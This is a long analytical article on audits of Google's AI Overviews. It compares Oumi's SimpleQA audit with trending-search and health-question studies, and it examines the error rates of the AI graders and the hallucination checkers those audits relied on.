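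None of these examples clearly shows a correct overview with a true detail that the links fail to support. Some of the 842 ungrounded correct overviews must contain such a detail, unless every unsupported detail in them was false. Without published examples, readers have little basis for judging how serious a typical case is.

### Facebook and Reddit

Oumi also counted the websites the overviews cited. Among 5,380 sources, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth. The Miami Herald text does not name the first or third, or give the number of citations for any site.

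Correct overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time and wrong ones 7% of the time. This difference is too small to show that relying on Facebook leads to wrong answers. If the percentages refer to overviews in the February round, 7% of the 137 wrong ones is about ten overviews, and three fewer would have removed the difference. If they refer to individual citations, the counts are larger, but a two-point gap could still be due to chance.

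The ranking alone does not show that the sources were bad. A museum's Facebook page could be a good source for its opening hours, while Cedella Marley's post was a poor source for the opening year because it did not mention the year. Oumi did not publish a support rate for each website, so its figures cannot show whether claims linked to Facebook or Reddit were supported less often than other claims.

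### More than half of the answers, not more than half of the links

Several news outlets made the sourcing result sound worse than it was. The New York Times wrote that the websites linked from ungrounded answers "did not completely support the information they provided". *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) left out "completely" and said that 56% of the accurate answers cited sources that "didn't actually support what they were asserting". *Analysis Finds That Google’s AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation* (Landymore) described the ungrounded answers similarly.

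Oumi counted supported claims and ungrounded overviews, so this result does not show that more than half of the links were wrong. It found support for two-thirds of the claims, but an overview with four useful links and one unsourced sentence still counted as ungrounded. Even then, the fact supporting that sentence may be elsewhere on the linked page. Chandler's wording would be accurate only if the unsupported claim were always the one that answered the question.

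Some reports also changed what the percentages were shares of. The New York Times gave 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers only, but TechSpot wrote that discrepancies between overviews and sources rose from 37% to 56% "of searches", and Landymore gave the same numbers as shares of all answers. In the full February round, ungrounded correct answers made up 52% of all the overviews Oumi graded. They would be a smaller share of searches, since many searches produce no overview.

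Popular Science's *Study* wrongly reported that overviews were "correct and reputably sourced" nine times out of ten. The 91% figure measures only correctness. Only 39% of the overviews were correct and had support for every claim, and Oumi's support check did not assess whether the sources were reputable.

The large totals of wrong answers in the headlines have a similar weakness. TechSpot got 57 million an hour by applying a 10% error rate to all of Google's roughly five trillion searches a year, as if every search produced an overview. Chandler assumed that half of them do and got 616 million a day, or about 26 million an hour. If overviews appear for 13.7% of searches, the rate Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, and 9% of them are wrong, the total is about 7 million an hour. This figure is uncertain too, because trending searches are not typical of all searches. All three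 calculations also assume that Google is wrong as often on everyday searches as on SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions.

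## How far the automated checks can be trusted

Google said Oumi's audit has "serious holes". Its spokesperson told Ortiz that the audit "uses one AI to grade another" and relies on an old benchmark "full of errors". Google also objected that the questions are unlike real searches, which would limit how widely the results apply but would not make the verdicts wrong.

The complaint about errors in SimpleQA's reference answers applies mainly to the 91% accuracy figure, because only GPT-5, which judged correctness, used those answers. HallOumi++ compared each claim with the linked passages, so a wrong reference answer could not make a supported claim look unsupported.

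Wrong reference answers could still change which overviews count as correct, and so change the finding that 57% of correct overviews were ungrounded. But the share would stay above half in both of the following cases. If all 137 overviews that GPT-5 marked wrong were really right, and their links supported every claim, the ungrounded share would be 842 of 1,609, or 52%. An overview can also be marked correct because it matches a wrong reference answer. If that happened on 3% of the questions, and all of those overviews were ungrounded, removing them would lower the share to 56%.

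### Errors in the reference answers

OpenAI's estimate that 3% of the questions are faulty comes from a test of 1,000 of them. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer these questions, and an AI grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong. They read all 56 and found that the grader had misjudged 15 and the annotator had made a mistake in 13. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Others had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

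This method misses an error if all the annotators relied on the same mistaken page, so 3% may be too low. Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later reviewed the set more thoroughly for *SimpleQA Verified*. They cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without search at each stage.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
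| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that leading models all answer correctly | 1,000 | 55.6% |

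Most of the questions Haas and colleagues removed had nothing wrong with them. Only one stage in the table removed questions because the answer was in doubt, and it removed 145 of 1,218, or 12%. They also corrected some reference answers and source links, but do not say how many.

The 12% is probably too high for SimpleQA as a whole. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they favoured those that three leading models had all been marked wrong on. Questions with wrong reference answers are likely to be among them, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

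The original set is also repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example. Near-duplicates provide less independent evidence than unrelated questions, so the margins of error calculated earlier for Oumi's results are slightly too narrow.

Webb replied to Google that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three points. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because Haas and colleagues deliberately kept the new set hard. Resolving the doubtful answers and accepting approximate numbers raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points, and removing the easy questions then lowered it by 2.8. The 4.4-point rise is a better guide to how much the faults matter, and a similar rise would take Oumi's 91% to about 95%, although the effect could differ for a system that uses search.

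Google's set would also have been a poor test of AI Overviews. Haas and colleagues built it to measure what a model can answer from memory, and they report that models with search tools answer nearly every question correctly. They therefore recommend it only for testing models without such tools.

### AI as a judge of correctness

Google's researchers use AI graders too. Haas and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mark the answers of every model they tested, including Gemini. The New York Times wrote that AI is the only efficient way to check so many answers, but acknowledged that the AI doing the checking can make mistakes as well.

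Such mistakes seem to be rare for short factual answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the AI grader on two. But when most answers are right, even a few wrongly rejected ones can be a large share of those marked wrong. In Wei and colleagues' test of 1,000 questions, the grader rejected 15 correct answers, more than a quarter of all the answers it marked wrong. If GPT-5 rejected correct overviews equally often, about 23 of the 137 overviews that Oumi counted as wrong would be right, and the overviews' error rate would be about 7% instead of 9%.

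To find the kinds of answer that cause trouble, Haas and colleagues had the AI grader mark each response ten times and read the ones on which its grades varied most. Some were correct but included extra information, as many AI Overviews do. Others gave a nearly correct number. Asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour, a model answered 180, based on three a minute, while the reference answer was 200. Haas and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions to deal with both problems. Webb does not say which instructions Oumi used.

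David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had disputed the audit without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures of its own. Such figures would help settle whether the 91% figure is right, but not the 57% figure, which depends on HallOumi++.

### HallOumi's test scores

Oumi has published no test results for HallOumi++. For the original model, Oumi reports a "macro F1" score of 77.2%.

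F1 combines two measures. For unsupported claims, *precision* is the share of the claims flagged as unsupported that really are, and *recall* is the share of all unsupported claims that the checker flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. It penalises a checker that does badly on the rarer kind. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are supported and a checker marks all 100 as supported. It gets 80% of its verdicts right, but its F1 is 89% for supported claims and zero for unsupported ones, so its macro F1 is 44%.

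The score comes from a test that Oumi built because it found public tests unreliable. The test has 2,089 examples, each with a document, a response and a verdict. A large Llama model produced the verdicts with some human involvement, and a language expert who checked 760 claims agreed with 94.5% of the verdicts. Since Oumi also trained HallOumi partly on data from a large Llama model, the test may favour HallOumi for making judgements similar to Llama's.

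On the same test, HallOumi's *balanced accuracy* was 74.8%. This is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags, so random guessing scores 50%. Other small checkers do about as well on a public collection of eleven test sets, where *HalluGuard* (2025) lists 77.4% for a checker from the *MiniCheck* project and 76.5% for Granite Guardian. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that popular detectors still have ample room to improve, and that asking a general-purpose AI model for a verdict works about as well as these detectors.

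For an audit, the direction of a checker's mistakes matters more than either score. Suppose the sources really support 80% of claims. A checker that passes 60% of supported claims and flags 90% of unsupported ones would report that 50% of claims are supported. A checker that passes 90% of supported claims and flags 60% of unsupported ones would report 80%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75%, but only the second gives the correct percentage. Oumi's published scores don't show which of the two HallOumi resembles.

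### Oumi's check by hand

Webb accepts that judge models make mistakes but argues that statistics can allow for them. Webb says that a person checked a small sample of the verdicts and that Oumi used the resulting error rates to put its results "within an acceptable range". Webb does not publish the range.

The argument is sound if the error rates are well known. Grading more overviews reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too strict. That correction requires a good estimate of how strict the judge is, and Webb gives only one example of the check. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negatives.

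Webb does not define "positive", but under either likely meaning the error rates, taken at face value, would barely change Oumi's finding that 67% of claims were supported. If "positive" means "supported", the judge never passed an unsupported claim but wrongly flagged about 3% of the supported ones, so the corrected share would be 69%. If it means "hallucinated", the judge never flagged a supported claim but missed about 3% of the unsupported ones, so the corrected share would be 66%.

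The bigger problem is that the sample is small. At about three claims each, 25 overviews contain about 75 claims. About 50 of those would be supported and 25 unsupported. If the judge got 12% of unsupported claims wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 25 of them.

An error rate well below 12% could undermine the headline result. If 106 of the 842 correct overviews judged ungrounded had failed by mistake, the ungrounded share of correct overviews would fall to half. An overview with three supported claims has a 14% chance of failing if each claim has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If half of the correct overviews were fully supported and each made three claims, these false alarms would be enough to raise the ungrounded share from 50% to Oumi's 57%.

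This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent and that the judge misses no unsupported claims. Missed claims would push the result the other way. Finding one or two mistakes among 50 supported claims does not rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%, or even 10%. Measuring a rate of 3% to within two points would take about 300 supported claims, or roughly 140 overviews.

It is also unclear which models the person checked. In the passage about the hand check, Webb writes "GPT-4" instead of GPT-5 and "HallOumi" instead of HallOumi++. These may be slips or shorthand. If they are not, Webb's post gives no error rates for the models that produced the results.

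### An independent check

The best outside evidence comes from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI Overviews on health questions. The study used a public version of HallOumi to check whether cited pages supported the statements in overviews. Two people then judged 100 of the statements.

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
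| **People: supported** | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| **People: not supported** | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| **Total** | 54 | 46 | 100 |

HallOumi agreed with the human readers on 81 of the 100 statements. Its macro F1 on these statements was 80%, close to the 77.2% in Oumi's own test. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, HallOumi rejected a statement that a person had accepted, so it was too strict, at least by the standard of these two readers.

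If the human verdicts are correct, HallOumi passed 51 of the 67 supported statements, a *sensitivity* of 76.1%, and rejected 30 of the 33 unsupported ones, a *specificity* of 90.9%.

These rates make it possible to correct a total even without knowing which individual verdicts are wrong. Let *s* be the true share of supported statements. HallOumi passes most of the supported statements and a few of the unsupported ones, so the share it reports is

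reported share = *s* × sensitivity + (1 − *s*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the full health study, HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. The corrected share is

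(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

or 56.7%. Agnoli and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6% for this figure, compared with only 46.1% to 48.2% for the uncorrected one. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from having just 100 human verdicts.

The human verdicts are also an imperfect benchmark. The two coders judged separate sets of 60 and 40 statements, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed. Some of the 16 rejected statements may also reflect a difference in standards, since Oumi designed HallOumi to make no assumptions, while a person may accept a reasonable inference.

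### A sensitivity test for Oumi's figures

Nobody has measured the same rates for HallOumi++ on Oumi's data. As a sensitivity test only, the formula can show what would happen if HallOumi++ made mistakes as often as the public model did on health statements. Oumi's 67% would become

(0.67 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.86

or 86%. The share of unsupported claims would fall from a third to about a seventh. Because the error rates come from so few statements, the plausible range runs from about 73% to 100%.

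The headline figure, that more than half of correct overviews are ungrounded, would also change. Among correct overviews, the share of supported claims would rise from 68.5% to about 89%. If each overview had three independent claims, about 70% would be fully supported and about 30% ungrounded.

There are good reasons not to treat these numbers as a corrected result. HallOumi++ is newer than the original HallOumi, and Webb describes it as more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues used a lighter version of the original and compressed it to run on a single consumer graphics card, which may have made it less accurate. Even the published score of 77.2% may not apply to the lighter version, because Oumi lists that score on its download page under the full model's name and gives no separate figure for the lighter one.

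The two models also had different tasks. HallOumi++ received short linked passages, while the model in the health study had to check whole web pages. These were often too long for it to read at once, so Agnoli and colleagues divided them into overlapping sections of 1,600 tokens, or roughly 1,200 words. If a sentence in an overview combined facts from the top and bottom of a long page, no single section might support it, although a person reading the page would see that it was right. Such false alarms are less likely with short passages.

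Health advice is harder to check than a date because an overview may reword a page's guidance, leave out a condition or combine two recommendations, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether the page still supports it. Many SimpleQA answers are years or names, which a passage either contains or lacks. This suggests that HallOumi++ made fewer mistakes on the claims that answered the questions, though perhaps not on the background details.

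Agnoli and colleagues also judged a whole paragraph or bullet point as one statement, passing it if the cited pages supported at least half of its factual sentences, whereas Oumi appears to have judged each sentence separately. An error rate for paragraphs under the half-or-more rule does not directly apply to single sentences.

Most of these differences suggest that HallOumi++ raised fewer false alarms than the public model did in the health study. But the headline figure is reliable only if the false-alarm rate was very low. If the rate was 24%, as in the health study, the figure is far too high, and even a rate of 5% would put it in doubt. Oumi could resolve much of this uncertainty by releasing the overviews, the linked passages and the verdicts, so that other people could check a larger sample.

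### One overview per question

Google does not always show the same overview for the same search, and even a perfect judge could grade only the overviews it received. To measure how much the sources change, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran each of 100 searches twice at the same moment, with the same location and type of device, and compared the two lists of sources. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of sources in both lists by the number of different sources across the two. For example, two lists of ten that share eight sources score 8/12, or 0.67.

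AI Overviews had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for Google's ordinary results. The overviews' average fell to 0.55 when one search came from a phone and the other from a desktop computer. Small changes in wording, such as "what's" for "what is", also led to different sources. When the sources differed more, the text of the overviews usually did too.

Grossman and colleagues did not test whether the links supported the text. But if repeating a search can replace several links, a claim supported in one overview may be unsupported in the next, even if Google words it the same way. Someone who repeats the search for the year the Bob Marley Museum opened may get the right date and better sources, but that would not show that Oumi recorded the first overview incorrectly.

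For the overall percentages, this variation is a smaller problem than a biased judge. Across 1,609 questions, lucky and unlucky captures largely cancel out, and the usual margin of error includes this kind of chance. The risk is greater for results based on small differences. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeatedly asked three other AI search tools the same consumer questions. In one sample of 200 questions about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World about 6%, but the margins of error were wide enough that chance could explain the order. Sielinski works for a company in the AI visibility business and did not test AI Overviews, but the same caution applies to Oumi's ranking of Facebook and Reddit among the most cited sites.

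Oumi had only one overview per question in each round, so it also cannot tell whether the same questions would produce ungrounded answers every time. Google may reliably find good sources for 43% of the questions it answers correctly and reliably fail on the rest, or every question may have a 43% chance on each search of getting an answer that the links fully support. Both would give the same total, but only in the second case would repeating the search often give the user a fully supported answer.

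## Two other audits of AI Overviews and why their rates differ

Google's remaining complaint about Oumi's audit is that its question set, SimpleQA, "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google", according to a company spokesperson quoted in the Miami Herald text.

Oumi found that 33% of claims lacked support in the linked text. Two larger audits from later in 2026 used different questions and got different rates. Xu and colleagues checked overviews for trending searches and put the share at 11%. Agnoli and colleagues checked overviews for health questions and put it at 53%, or 43% after correcting for the strictness of their checker.

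### Which searches are typical?

Google has a point, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard and each has one indisputable answer, unlike many real searches. Grossman and colleagues' test set includes "public aid office locations", "star lamp projector galaxy" and "free rabies shot near Alicante, Spain".

Their study also measured how often different searches produce overviews. In December 2025, they ran 5,000 searches from ORCAS, a collection of real users' queries, and Google showed an overview for 51.5% of them. For short factual questions such as "when was the first cell phone call made", the rate was 86.2%. SimpleQA's questions have the same form, although they tend to be more obscure.

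SimpleQA leaves out questions that call for an explanation, which Google often answers with an overview. Xu and colleagues found overviews for 84% of their searches beginning with "how", 73% of those beginning with "why" and 48% of those beginning with "who".

The other two audits did not use typical searches either. Trending searches reflect the day's news, and just over half of those Xu and colleagues studied were about sport. Grossman and colleagues got an overview for only 8.1% of the trending searches they tried, compared with 51.5% for ORCAS. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may under-represent rare searches and those not tied to current events, which are the kind SimpleQA contains. The health questions come from a test for chatbots and have a median length of 31 words.

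Google's objection therefore limits how far Oumi's 33% can be generalised, but it gives no reason to think the rate for ordinary searches is lower. Google could measure that rate by drawing a random sample from its own search logs.

### Trending searches

Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the trending searches that Google lists for the United States in 19 categories. They entered each one into Google in a fresh browser with no search history. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews. Their software expanded each overview, saved its text and links, and downloaded the main text of the cited pages.

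Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, then did the checking in two steps. It first split each overview into single facts, reworded so that each made sense on its own. An overview about the 2026 NFL draft, at which American football teams pick new players, became 13 claims. One covered the dates and the city, another the draft's three-day length, and another ABC's plans to broadcast it. Grok was instructed to leave out opinions, vague statements and advice to the reader.

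Grok then compared each claim with the full text of all the pages that the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Claim in the overview | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same fact | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars ceremony would end at around 10:30 p.m. | The previous year's finishing time and the show's usual length | 4.4% |
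| Ambiguous | *Good Grief*, the first feature film Dan Levy directed, dates from 2024 | One page gives 2023 and another gives 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | The spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but no mention of AXS | 7.0% |

"Clear" and "vague" claims count as supported and the rest as unsupported. Of the 98,020 claims Grok checked, 10,816 (11.0%) were unsupported. Counting the vague claims as unsupported too would raise the rate to 15.4%.

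These labels separate contradictions from omissions, which Oumi's published totals do not. A claim was about 2.6 times as likely to be missing from the cited pages as to contradict one of them, so most of the unsupported claims may be true. For example, AXS may well have sold Coachella tickets, even though none of the linked pages mentioned it.

Two people checked both steps of Grok's work. In a sample of 100 overviews, they found fault with only 24 of the 1,379 claims Grok had extracted, but Grok had missed another 273 facts, about one in six. In the NFL example, the overview named ESPN as a broadcaster, but Grok left this out of its list of claims. The 11% therefore covers only the facts Grok extracted. If Grok tended to miss facts that were harder to support, the true rate would be higher.

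To test the labels, the same two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. They found the other two, one "clear" and one "vague", too generous. This suggests that Grok rarely rejects a claim that has support.

The check is weaker evidence of how often Grok accepts an unsupported claim, because it covered only 20 of the almost 83,000 claims labeled "clear". One of those 20 labels was wrong, or 5%. If 5% of all the claims Grok accepted were unsupported, the overall rate would rise from 11.0% to about 15.5%. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether the mislabeled claim was unsupported or only "vague", in which case the rate would barely change.

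### Pages that Grok could not read

The software did not download posts from Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, because many of them require a login or block automated visitors. About 14% of the links in the overviews led to such sites. If a Facebook post was the only source for a claim, Grok would have labelled the claim "omitted" because it had nothing to compare it with.

Xu and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Of the 9,449 claims labelled "incorrect" or "omitted", 5,658 appeared in overviews with at least one link to a social or video site. If the unread posts supported every one of those claims, 3,791 would remain. Adding the 1,367 ambiguous claims gives

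(3,791 + 1,367) / 98,020 ≈ 5.3%

This is the lowest rate consistent with the missing posts, and it is probably too low. It assumes that a single link to YouTube accounts for every incorrect or omitted claim in an overview. It also treats claims as supported even when a readable page contradicts them. If a Facebook post agreed with such a claim, the sources would conflict, and the claim would move from "incorrect" to "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. Treating only the omitted claims as supported gives a minimum of about 6.7%.

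Pages that change quickly caused a smaller error. Google can take the temperature in an overview from a live weather feed, but the software might download the linked forecast hours later, after the temperature has changed. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims had support. But there were only 128 climate overviews. If they contained an average number of claims, leaving them out would lower the overall rate of unsupported claims from 11.0% to about 10%.

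### Health questions

On 16–18 September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 questions into Google Search from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI created to test AI models. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of the questions, and the overviews averaged 283 words.

They compared each statement, meaning a paragraph or bullet point, with the pages it linked to. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the linked pages included that advice.

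Only about half of the statements went through this test.

| Type of statement | Number | Share of all statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited but not supported | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Cited, but a linked page was unreadable and the others gave no support | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

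The first two rows add up to 12,175 statements, of which 47.1% were supported, or 56.7% after the correction described earlier.

Some statements linked to unreadable pages, which adds some uncertainty. Agnoli and colleagues counted such a statement as supported if a readable page supported it, and otherwise excluded it. Counting all the excluded statements as supported would raise the uncorrected rate from 47.1% to 56%, while counting them all as unsupported would lower it to 39%.

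Statements without citations made up a quarter of the overviews' content, excluding headings and conversational text. If they counted as unsupported, the share of supported statements would fall from 47% to 33%. That would be too harsh on common knowledge, but for a user trying to confirm a dose or a warning sign, a missing link is no more helpful than one that doesn't support the statement.

No sources were cited in 9.4% of overviews, or in 17.6% of those answering questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk. Long questions explain part of both rates. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, 5.8% of overviews had no sources, and the rate for high-risk questions was only slightly higher than for the rest.

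### The three audits compared

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Hard factual questions from SimpleQA | Trending searches | Health questions from HealthBench |
| Date | February 2026 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Overviews checked | 1,609 | 7,491 | 3,474 |
| Unit | A claim, probably a sentence | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
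| Text shown to the judge | The linked passages | The full text of every page cited in the overview | The full text of the pages cited for that statement |
| Judge model | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast | The public HallOumi classifier |
| Unsupported | 33% | 11% | 53% (43% corrected) |

The audits differ in every row of the table, so no study has yet shown how much each difference contributes to the gap between their rates. The published details make some explanations more plausible than others.

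The audits may count claims differently. Suppose an AI Overview says "The Aldmere lighthouse, which Hester Vane designed, opened in 1871 and is 31 metres tall", and the linked pages support everything except the height. Xu and colleagues would count three claims, one of them unsupported. If Oumi counts by sentence, it would count the whole sentence as a single unsupported claim.

This could explain most of the gap between 11% and 33%. If 11% of single facts lack support, and every sentence contains three facts, the share of sentences with at least one unsupported fact is

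1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.30

or 30%. The calculation assumes that unsupported facts are spread at random. In practice they probably cluster in the same sentences, which would make the share lower. Oumi has not published how many facts its claims contained.

The counting method that Agnoli and colleagues used does not explain the high rate for health questions, because under their half-or-more rule a long paragraph could pass with several unsupported sentences.

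The three audits differ in which pages they check for support. Suppose one bullet point in an overview gives a lighthouse's opening date and links to a history of the building. A second bullet point names Vane as the designer and links to a photo gallery that doesn't mention her, although the history page does. Xu and colleagues would accept the designer's name, because they search every page the overview cites, about eight on average. Agnoli and colleagues would reject it, because they check only the gallery. Oumi would probably accept it if Vane's name appeared in the passage that the overview links to on the history page, but not if it appeared only further down.

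Xu and colleagues therefore use the most lenient rule, which checks whether support exists anywhere in the cited pages. The stricter rule for the health questions is closer to the experience of a user who clicks the link beside a sentence. Both rules are reasonable, but a misplaced link lowers the support rate only under the stricter one.

Xu and colleagues found that 94.8% of the claims in their 74 health overviews were supported, the best result of any category, so the subject of health does not explain the high rate in the health study. But they told Grok to leave out advice, instructions and recommendations to the reader. The sentence telling the parent to keep the child awake is an instruction, so it probably would not have reached Grok's second step.

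Health overviews contain a lot of advice, which is harder to match to a source than a date or a name. A page may recommend something only for certain patients, and the overview may drop the condition. Both studies may be right about health, because one covers facts and the other covers a mixture of facts and advice.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their support rate is lower partly because their questions were more complex than trending searches. Their data support this only modestly. The share of cited statements that had support was 47.1% overall, 49.9% for single questions of 44 words or fewer, and 52.2% for the questions they classed as least complex.

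Even a short health question may be harder than a trending search, though. Dozens of news sites report the winner of an Oscar, so Google has many pages to choose from, several with the same facts. A question about one patient's symptoms may have no page that covers the whole case. SimpleQA questions could be harder for a similar reason, since a detail about an obscure award may appear on only a few pages.

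Agnoli and colleagues also point to the different judge models. Correcting for HallOumi's errors reduces the unsupported share in their study from 53% to 43%, with a margin of error from 31% to 55%. Grok may have accepted too many claims as supported, and correcting for that could raise the 11% to about 15%. The gap would still be at least twofold, so the judges' errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

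Agnoli and colleagues say Oumi's 67% support rate came from the same HallOumi classifier they used. But Oumi used HallOumi++, so the difference between those two audits' rates could also come partly from the classifier.

When a linked page was unreadable, Oumi excluded the whole overview. Agnoli and colleagues excluded the statement unless another linked page supported it. Xu and colleagues kept the claim and counted it as unsupported if none of the other pages backed it, which inflates their unsupported rate, though it was still the lowest of the three. If the audits had included every Facebook post and YouTube video, the gap between their rates would probably be wider.

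The audits' dates may explain some of the difference, because Google changes its models and ranking during the year. Oumi found a large change between October and February on the same questions. But the middle audit found the lowest rate, so the three results do not form a trend.

A direct test would apply each method to the same overviews. Xu and colleagues have released their data and code, as have Agnoli and colleagues, so other researchers could apply each study's rules to the other's overviews without running new searches. For example, they could check each statement in the health study's overviews against its own links, then against every link in the overview. The difference between the two results would show how much of the 53% comes from misplaced citations.

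### Why the audits agree about whole answers

Oumi's rate of unsupported claims is three times that of Xu and colleagues, but the two audits nearly agree on the share of overviews that contain at least one. Xu and colleagues found support for every claim in 3,141 of 7,491 overviews (41.9%), so 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim.

Oumi's headline figure of 56% covers only correct answers, but the comparison needs the share of all overviews that had an unsupported claim. Of the overviews Oumi checked, 52% were correct but had such a claim. Another 9% were wrong, and Webb does not report how many of those had one, so the share is between 52% and 61%. It is probably towards the upper end, because about half of the claims in the wrong overviews were unsupported.

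Such different rates can lead to similar totals because the overviews differ in how many claims they contain. Those for trending searches contained about 13 claims each, and Oumi's contained about three. If claims were independent and 11% of them lacked support, 78% of overviews with 13 claims would have at least one unsupported claim, but only 30% of those with three would. The actual share for trending searches was lower, at 58%, because unsupported claims cluster in some overviews.

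The overviews for trending searches had an average of 1.4 unsupported claims each, compared with about 1.0 in Oumi's audit. Their rate of unsupported claims is still lower because they also had far more supported claims.

The total for whole overviews, unlike the rate for claims, doesn't depend on how an auditor divides sentences into claims. In the lighthouse example, the sentence with the unsupported height counts as one unsupported claim out of one or one out of three, depending on the division, but the overview fails either way. Totals for whole overviews are therefore comparable between two audits that define a claim differently, as long as their judges are equally strict.

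However, the judges did not see the same amount of text. Some of Oumi's overviews would have passed if the judge had seen full pages, and social media posts could also have supplied missing support for some of the trending overviews. The match between 58% and a figure of 52% to 61% is partly luck and doesn't confirm either number, but it makes it less likely that Oumi's result for whole answers is specific to SimpleQA or to HallOumi++.

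The total also doesn't show how much of each overview lacks support. In the median overview for a trending search, 93% of the claims had support. Nearly 62% of the overviews had support for at least 90% of their claims, and fewer than 3% had support for less than half. Most of these overviews are therefore well supported, even though most contain at least one claim that the links do not back up.

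### Before and after these audits

Unsupported citations were a problem in AI search before Google launched AI Overviews. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge the citations in answers from earlier systems. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to, according to the summary by Grossman and colleagues. The three audits of AI Overviews instead report shares of claims or statements. If a sentence has one link that supports it and one that doesn't, the sentence is supported but half of its citations fail. The 2023 result therefore cannot show whether AI search has improved, but it does show that human judges also found unsupported citations.

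All three audits of AI Overviews predate Google's move to Gemini 4 in November 2026. Schwartz notes that Google announced the new model a couple of days after starting to roll out a broad update to its search ranking. The ranking supplies the pages and the model writes the summary, so a change in support rates since the autumn could come from either change. Repeating an audit with the same questions and judge would show whether support had improved, but not which update was responsible.

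## Why a correct answer can carry a citation that does not support it

The three audits compared finished overviews with the pages they linked to. None had access to the process Google used to produce the text, so they measure how often the linked pages fail to support an overview but cannot explain why. At least six causes are plausible, and several could apply to the same overview.

### Six possible causes

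Gemini may answer from facts it learned in training rather than from the pages it retrieves. It could write that the invented Aldmere lighthouse opened in 1871 whatever the search returned. If this is common, overviews with poor links should be about as accurate as those with good ones, and altering the retrieved pages should often leave the answer unchanged.

Memory alone probably can't explain every correct answer in Oumi's audit, because Gemini 3 without search was right at most 72% of the time in Google's test, while the overviews were right 91% of the time. If the two rates are comparable, the overviews needed search to answer at least 19% of the questions correctly, but memory could have been enough for most of the rest.

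Google may also attach links to text the model has already written. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written text with sources, calls this "post-generation" attribution. In the more common "post-retrieval" approach, the system fetches pages before the model writes. Google seems to do some of both, since the model receives search results and a later step looks for pages that corroborate the response. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, its models identify "more supporting web pages" while they generate a response. This leaves open whether a page found at this stage can still change the text. If it can't, many links would probably lead to pages that cover the same subject as the sentence but don't contain the fact it states.

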